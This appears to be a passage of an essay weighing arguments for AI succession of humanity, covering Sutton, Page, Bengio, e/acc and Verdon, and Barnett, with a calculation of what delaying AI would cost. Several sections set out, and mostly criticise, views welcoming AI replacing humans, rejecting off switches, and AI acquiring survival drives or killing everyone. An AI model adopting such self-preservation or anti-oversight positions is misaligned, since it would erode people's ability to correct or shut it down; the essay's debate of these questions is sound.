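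The commentator takes the idea of unconscious successors seriously. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as there is a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires. If a machine without experience can have these, a person could in principle survive as an "AI zombie", and might still gain knowledge or complete projects. But probably few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If we would find such a life worthless for ourselves, a world full of such lives is a poor replacement for humanity. The commentator thinks the argument for succession is much stronger when the successors are conscious and inherit our better qualities.

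Yudkowsky and Soares add that consciousness wouldn't be enough to make AI succession acceptable. A conscious AI might have no interest in creating other happy minds, and could fill the galaxies with something pointless. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humanity and several young alien civilisations for fuel, then builds endless puppet shows with no audience. An engineer had hoped the AI would value complexity, and the shows are very complex, with no two alike. Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming that AI built by present methods would end up with values far from ours. People who expect AI to absorb human values from human writing will be less worried, although Bengio points out that the same writing is full of the drive to survive and control.

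### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

The charge of speciesism comes from debates about animals. The idea is that pain matters equally whoever feels it, so people shouldn't ignore a pig's pain just because the pig isn't human. If an AI can suffer, it is hard to see why its suffering should matter less because it is made of silicon.

This is a good argument for treating conscious AIs well, but not for replacing humanity with them. Equal concern for humans and AIs would rule out sacrificing eight billion people for the AIs' benefit. The argument also protects pigs because it doesn't depend on how clever they are. In Page's future, the best intelligence wins the competition for resources. That ranks beings by ability, a standard that would allow humans to treat pigs however they like.

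Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge for another reason. They say they care about all minds, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they object to building it soon because they expect it to kill everyone and ruin the future for other minds. Most possible minds don't value diversity, they argue, so a tolerant person who gives absolute power to the first superintelligence may prevent any other civilisation from existing. They propose backing off until people understand much better what they are creating.

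Some successionists count the happiness of all possible future beings and think failing to create billions of blissful AIs would be an enormous loss. But the larger the future at stake, the more it is worth waiting to get it right. A fifty-year delay matters little compared with whether our successors are good or bad for millions of years. Waiting would mainly harm people who die in the meantime and whom advanced AI might have saved, and these are the people successionists supposedly care too little about.

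A simpler defence of preferring humans, published in Vox, is that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." Racists have defended their preferences in a similar way, so this argument can't justify every preference. But people may favour their own children without harming anyone else's. Declining to build an AI likewise harms no existing being, while building one that replaces humanity would harm a great many.

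### Consent and the comfortable retirement

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This condition largely answers the objection that succession means mass murder. If people gradually chose over several centuries to merge with machines or have fewer children, and anyone could refuse, humanity could end without anyone killing it, though some people would still regret its end.

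A handful of companies racing to build superintelligence is not much like this. Patel argued that future humans could be Nazis, and that we wouldn't happily hand them power just because they were our descendants. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or the states they live in. That is true, but their lack of influence doesn't mean they have consented to a nuclear war.

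He also warned humans against feeling entitled to always get their way because they were here first. In the Wall Street Journal he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't, but they do try to teach the child to be honest and kind, as Patel said. Courts and police can also restrain the child as an adult, because no child has grown up able to overpower everyone else on Earth.

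For succession to be voluntary, people who refuse it need somewhere to live and a way to stop AIs from taking it. A comfortable retirement for humanity would need similar protection. Retired people can rely on their pensions because they have legal rights and can vote, and humans might have neither once AIs held all the power. Sutton's condition therefore seems to require lasting human control over at least some of what AI does, but he tells people not to insist on such control.

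### Playing dice, and the proposal to make it a crime

Lovely described Page's charge of speciesism and asked Bengio about such arguments. Bengio said they gave him "the creeps". He feared that someone would build machines that were superior to humans and pursued their own goals instead of people's. "I think it's playing dice with humanity's future", he said, and he thought it should be a crime, like human cloning. When Lovely asked what exactly he would forbid, Bengio said he would forbid creating, or working towards, AI systems that "could overpower us and have their own self interest by design".

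Jacobin printed the remark in January 2024 as "What they want, I think it's playing dice with humanity's future", and presented it as a response to Page and Sutton. In the transcript, "what they want" belongs to the previous sentence and refers to what a dangerous AI would want. Bengio was objecting to the two men's arguments, but readers of the magazine could easily think "they" meant Page and Sutton.

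His proposed crime covers only deliberately giving self-interest to an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity. A company whose AI picked up a survival goal by accident would not be guilty, and neither would a professor who lectured in praise of succession. When Lovely pointed out that the leading companies also want to build superhuman AI, Bengio first mentioned the money, then said many people there were betting on AI that is both safe and powerful. He called that bet reasonable if they could solve the technical and political problems.

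The phrase "work towards" could still be hard to apply. Sutton believes that having goals is the essence of intelligence, and he wants AI that learns from its own experience by seeking rewards. A prosecutor might say this is deliberately building self-interested AI, while Sutton could say it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A cloning law is easier to apply because everyone can recognise a cloned baby. Banning specific acts, such as training a highly capable AI to resist shutdown, would probably be better. Bengio also admitted that no law could force China or Russia to obey, which is one reason he wanted defensive laboratories.

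Of the people Bengio was asked about, Sutton fits in part his description of those who might be happy to see humanity replaced. Sutton welcomes succession, dislikes the idea of an off switch, and has challenged the assumption that AI should always share our goals, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports. But he wants the change to be voluntary, and Landymore notes that he doesn't run a big technology company. Page better matches the powerful person Bengio described to CNBC, though the evidence for his views is second-hand. Faggella wants a successor, but only a worthy one. None of these statements shows that anyone has tried to give an AI a will to survive, or would do so against the wishes of everyone else. The researcher at the cocktail party Vox described may be the most worrying of them, since he was untroubled by human extinction and worked at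 a company that builds advanced AI.

It is not clear whether any of them has answered Bengio by name. Sutton came close in a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, when he argued that people and groups with something to gain were whipping up excessive fear of AI, though he did not name them in the remark reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Bengio runs a nonprofit whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Sutton gave a more substantial answer in Singapore, where he argued that fearful attempts at control could divide parties who are well able to live together in peace. Bengio's doubts about deals with a stronger AI apply to that answer too.

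## Effective accelerationism and the case for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, which develops energy-efficient AI hardware. He introduced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The name is a response to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause human extinction. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and anyone else who, as they saw it, wanted to control people's lives.

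The movement soon had powerful sympathisers. According to Vox, the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Extropic.

Verdon's posts are a poor guide to what he believes. In a July 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character". He said he had decided to take the opposite of the prevailing position to create a counterweight, wherever his own opinions lay between safety and unlimited acceleration. His long interviews are probably more reliable.

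### The argument from thermodynamics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the movement's philosophy. Bayeslord is another pseudonymous founder. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics favour matter that captures free energy, which is energy available to do work, and converts it to entropy.
2. Living things are good at this because they copy themselves, and intelligence helps them find more energy.
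3. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and intelligence will need non-biological hardware to reach it.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on how matter adapts to a source of energy, which builds on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, the theorem compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards:

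P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore extremely unlikely to reverse itself, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But this compares a process with its own reverse, not two possible futures. England's extension does compare different outcomes, but their probabilities also depend on their energies and on how easily the system can move between them. So it doesn't follow that the universe favours whichever civilisation uses the most energy. Rapid entropy production isn't specific to growing civilisations either, since a nuclear war would also cause it.

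Even if the physics were right, a tendency in nature can show people what will be difficult to prevent, but not what they should want. A reader commenting below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but nobody would consider this a reason to let her die.

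Verdon sometimes replies that progress is inevitable. In the Manifold interview he said that nobody has the power to stop it, but he also warned that a world government might stifle it and leave humanity defenceless against an asteroid. Progress needs a movement to defend it only if people can stop it, and in that case they still have to decide whether they should.

He made a better argument in December 2023, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said that life and consciousness are precious and that people have a responsibility to expand them because "the options are to grow or die". This argument starts from a value many people share instead of trying to derive a moral conclusion from physics alone. Its weak point is the choice between growing and dying. A civilisation that must eventually spread to other planets doesn't have to build superintelligence as fast as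 it can, and it won't spread anywhere if it destroys itself first.

Verdon also wants to measure progress by the free energy a civilisation captures, using the Kardashev scale. In Carl Sagan's version of the scale, a civilisation that uses P watts has the rating

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives it a rating of about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, and every tenfold increase adds 0.1. The rating is the same whether the energy goes to happy people, miserable people or machines that feel nothing. Verdon argues that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of a creature's chances of survival, so it is better to maximise survival directly. Pain may have evolved as such a signal, but a person with harmless chronic pain still has good reason to want it gone. Beff Jezos and bayeslord assert, without showing why, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would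 lose out to conscious ones.

### Does e/acc want humans replaced?

Critics often quote the founders' remark that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds don't have to be made of living tissue. In the same text, Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, and the founders recommend working directly on technology to move consciousness to non-biological hardware. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concluded that, if one takes superhuman AI seriously, the movement's aim is to speed up humanity's extinction and replacement by machines.

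This goes further than the founders wrote. They did not call for anyone's death, and choosing to move your mind to a computer is very different from being killed by one. But the founders didn't make human survival a condition. They compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth.

When Fridman asked whether AI would replace humans, Verdon said humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI "not anchored to anything biological". Fridman then raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replied that customers select AIs that are useful to them, much as people turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable account of the market today, but dogs never became cleverer than their owners, and selection by customers would weaken once AIs did most of the buying and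 selling.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called it a smear to suggest that anyone who accepts non-biological minds is content with an AI that kills everyone. The commenter reported that Verdon didn't expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But an outcome's lower value is no reason to think it unlikely. The argument also doesn't rule out a conscious AI that kills everyone and then makes more minds like itself.

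By 2026 Verdon was emphasizing cooperation more. He told Manifold that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other, and said AI might help people redesign their own genes. He expected humanity's future to take several paths, including unchanged humans, rapidly evolving humans, mergers with machines, and machines with no tie to humanity. He said he was "at peace" with all of them happening, though he thought unchanged humans would gradually die out.

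He said that present AI systems have little or no interest in surviving, but that if this changed, people who want to unplug them or bomb data centres could provoke a war. He is interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines, as well as aligning machines with human wishes. Bengio would see this as preparing people to accept survival as a goal for AI, which he thinks nobody should give it.

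Other adherents have more familiar hopes. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* presents the movement as a revival of older enthusiasm for biotechnology, mind uploading and space travel, with a strong libertarian slant. People can want these things entirely for humanity's sake, and an investor may use the label only to oppose regulation.

The e/acc movement doesn't require its members to want humans replaced. Verdon is a successionist in the broad sense, since he accepts a future that might belong to machines. But he says he wants to prevent a war between humans and AIs, and he doesn't fit Bengio's description of someone who would deliberately unleash such a machine on humanity.

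### The danger of central control

The movement's strongest answer to people like Bengio is that restricting AI would be worse than the dangers they want to prevent. Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is that control of AI could end up "in the hands of the very few", especially if companies and governments combine. He called the resulting authoritarian control "the darkest timeline". He argued that people have often done horrible things with too much power, whereas fear of rogue AI rests on science fiction.

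In 2026 he described how safety policy could lead there. A few countries can't halt AI on their own, he argued, because others would overtake them. A worldwide halt would need an authority able to police "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. Even if well-meaning people created that authority, it would attract people who want power for themselves. They could then use the only advanced AI to manipulate everyone else until democracy was an illusion.

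Verdon would instead spread capabilities as widely as possible. He favours open models, AI that individuals own and control, and a right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. He borrows an idea from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many components so that damage to one doesn't destroy it. He argues that a society with many competing centres can likewise recover when someone corrupts one of them, while a society with a single central authority fails if that authority is corrupted.

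Quantum error correction works only if errors are rare enough and don't spread faster than the system can correct them. In this analogy, an AI that copies itself and attacks other systems is an error that spreads. Wide access would protect humanity from a dictator, but it would also give many more successionists a chance to act, which would be dangerous unless defenders usually win.

Verdon makes a related argument from Fisher's theorem in biology, which says that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. He concludes that societies should keep experimenting. His interviewer, the physicist Steve Hsu, suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variation if they could reduce the risk of it going terribly wrong for humans. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because removing extreme outcomes also removes the great discoveries. But societies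 often make such trades. Drug companies, for example, still discover new medicines even though they test them on a few volunteers before selling them to millions. Extinction is also a special case, because it would end all the experiments at once.

Verdon came closest to replying to Bengio when Fridman read out four proposals from a 2023 paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: independent audits of AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safety measures when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. He called the one-third share arbitrary, expected the market to produce auditors without a law, and warned of a "government backed AI cartel". He was responding to these proposals, not to Bengio's warning about people who would welcome replacement.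 In the 2026 interview he mentioned Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not Bengio.

None of the four proposals needs a world government, so his argument is much stronger against a global pause than against audits. He accepts liability, but it works badly for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Bengio agrees with him about the danger of a dictatorship built with AI and therefore wants to divide control as well as restrict access.

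Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary, perhaps with a central body that makes one simple choice, as a central bank sets interest rates. For now, he still prefers no regulation. In a debate posted in April 2026 as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, he faced Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin fears both concentrated power and loss of control, and his alternative, d/acc, would accelerate more carefully to avoid them, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

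### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends rapid progress without appealing to thermodynamics. He describes his case as an application of ordinary utilitarian principles, not as e/acc. He gives weight to the preferences of everyone who has them and accepts some regulation.

Barnett begins with a common argument for delay: extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability justifies almost any delay. He replies that this holds for extinction by asteroid but might not hold for extinction by AI. He argues that AIs that killed everyone could still build a great civilisation, and that someone who counts all minds equally should count theirs. He sees no good reason to assume their civilisation would be worth less than a human one.

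Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy for the people alive at the time. But he argues that if the distant future would be about equally good with humans or AIs in charge, the interests of people alive now should decide the matter, and many of them will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure. He concludes that speed looks better to anyone who puts the risk of extinction fairly low, for instance below 15%. He adds that a pause would require a lot of coercion, and that nobody can be sure people would use the extra time well.

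It is hard to know whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, but this uncertainty is also a reason to wait if researchers could use the time to learn which kinds of training make AIs cooperative.

Bengio answered the general case for speed in July 2024. He wrote that the accelerationist bet would be "not worth much" if medicine soon doubled human life expectancy but everyone risked dying or losing their freedom. He would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and use the time to learn how to control the risks. He also compared AI risk to pollution, since in both cases a company profits while everyone bears the harm.

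### What a delay would cost

A rough calculation shows how far a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a five-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 3.75% of the people now alive. With all lives counted equally and future generations left out, the delay would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 3.75 percentage points.

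| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | Share of a 10% risk this would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 million | 0.75 points | 7.5% |
| 5 years | 300 million | 3.75 points | 37.5% |
| 10 years | 600 million | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points | Impossible |

Barnett has a point, because a long delay is hard to justify on these assumptions. If the risk of extinction were only 2%, even a five-year delay that removed it would cause more deaths than it prevented. But he overstates the harm when he says that setting medicine back a decade could contribute to about a billion early deaths, since only about 600 million people die in a decade at the present rate. His 15% threshold is also misleading, because the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk as well as how large the risk is. If the risk were 15%,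 a five-year delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the risk to 11.25%.

The assumptions strongly favor speed, because no AI could prevent every death on the day it arrived, and people would need years to test treatments and build hospitals. If it prevented only half of the deaths in those five years, the break-even point would fall to about 1.9 percentage points. It is lower still for Bengio's own example of curing cancer. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a cure came five years later, about 0.6% of the people now alive would die of cancer in the meantime.

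Counting lives equally also affects the comparison. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. If AI gave an old person only ten more years, delay would mean far fewer lost years of life than the table suggests. If AI ended ageing, as Barnett hopes it might, the old would lose about as many years by dying as the young.

Leaving out future generations affects the conclusion most. If future generations count, and human descendants are worth more than whatever would replace them, a tiny reduction in risk could justify a long delay. If AI successors would be just as valuable, as Barnett thinks they may be, the case for delay depends much more on how it would affect people alive today.

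A delay alone does not stop a person who wants AI to replace humanity, because that person can wait. It helps against successionists only if others use the time to build defences or decide who should have access to the most powerful systems.
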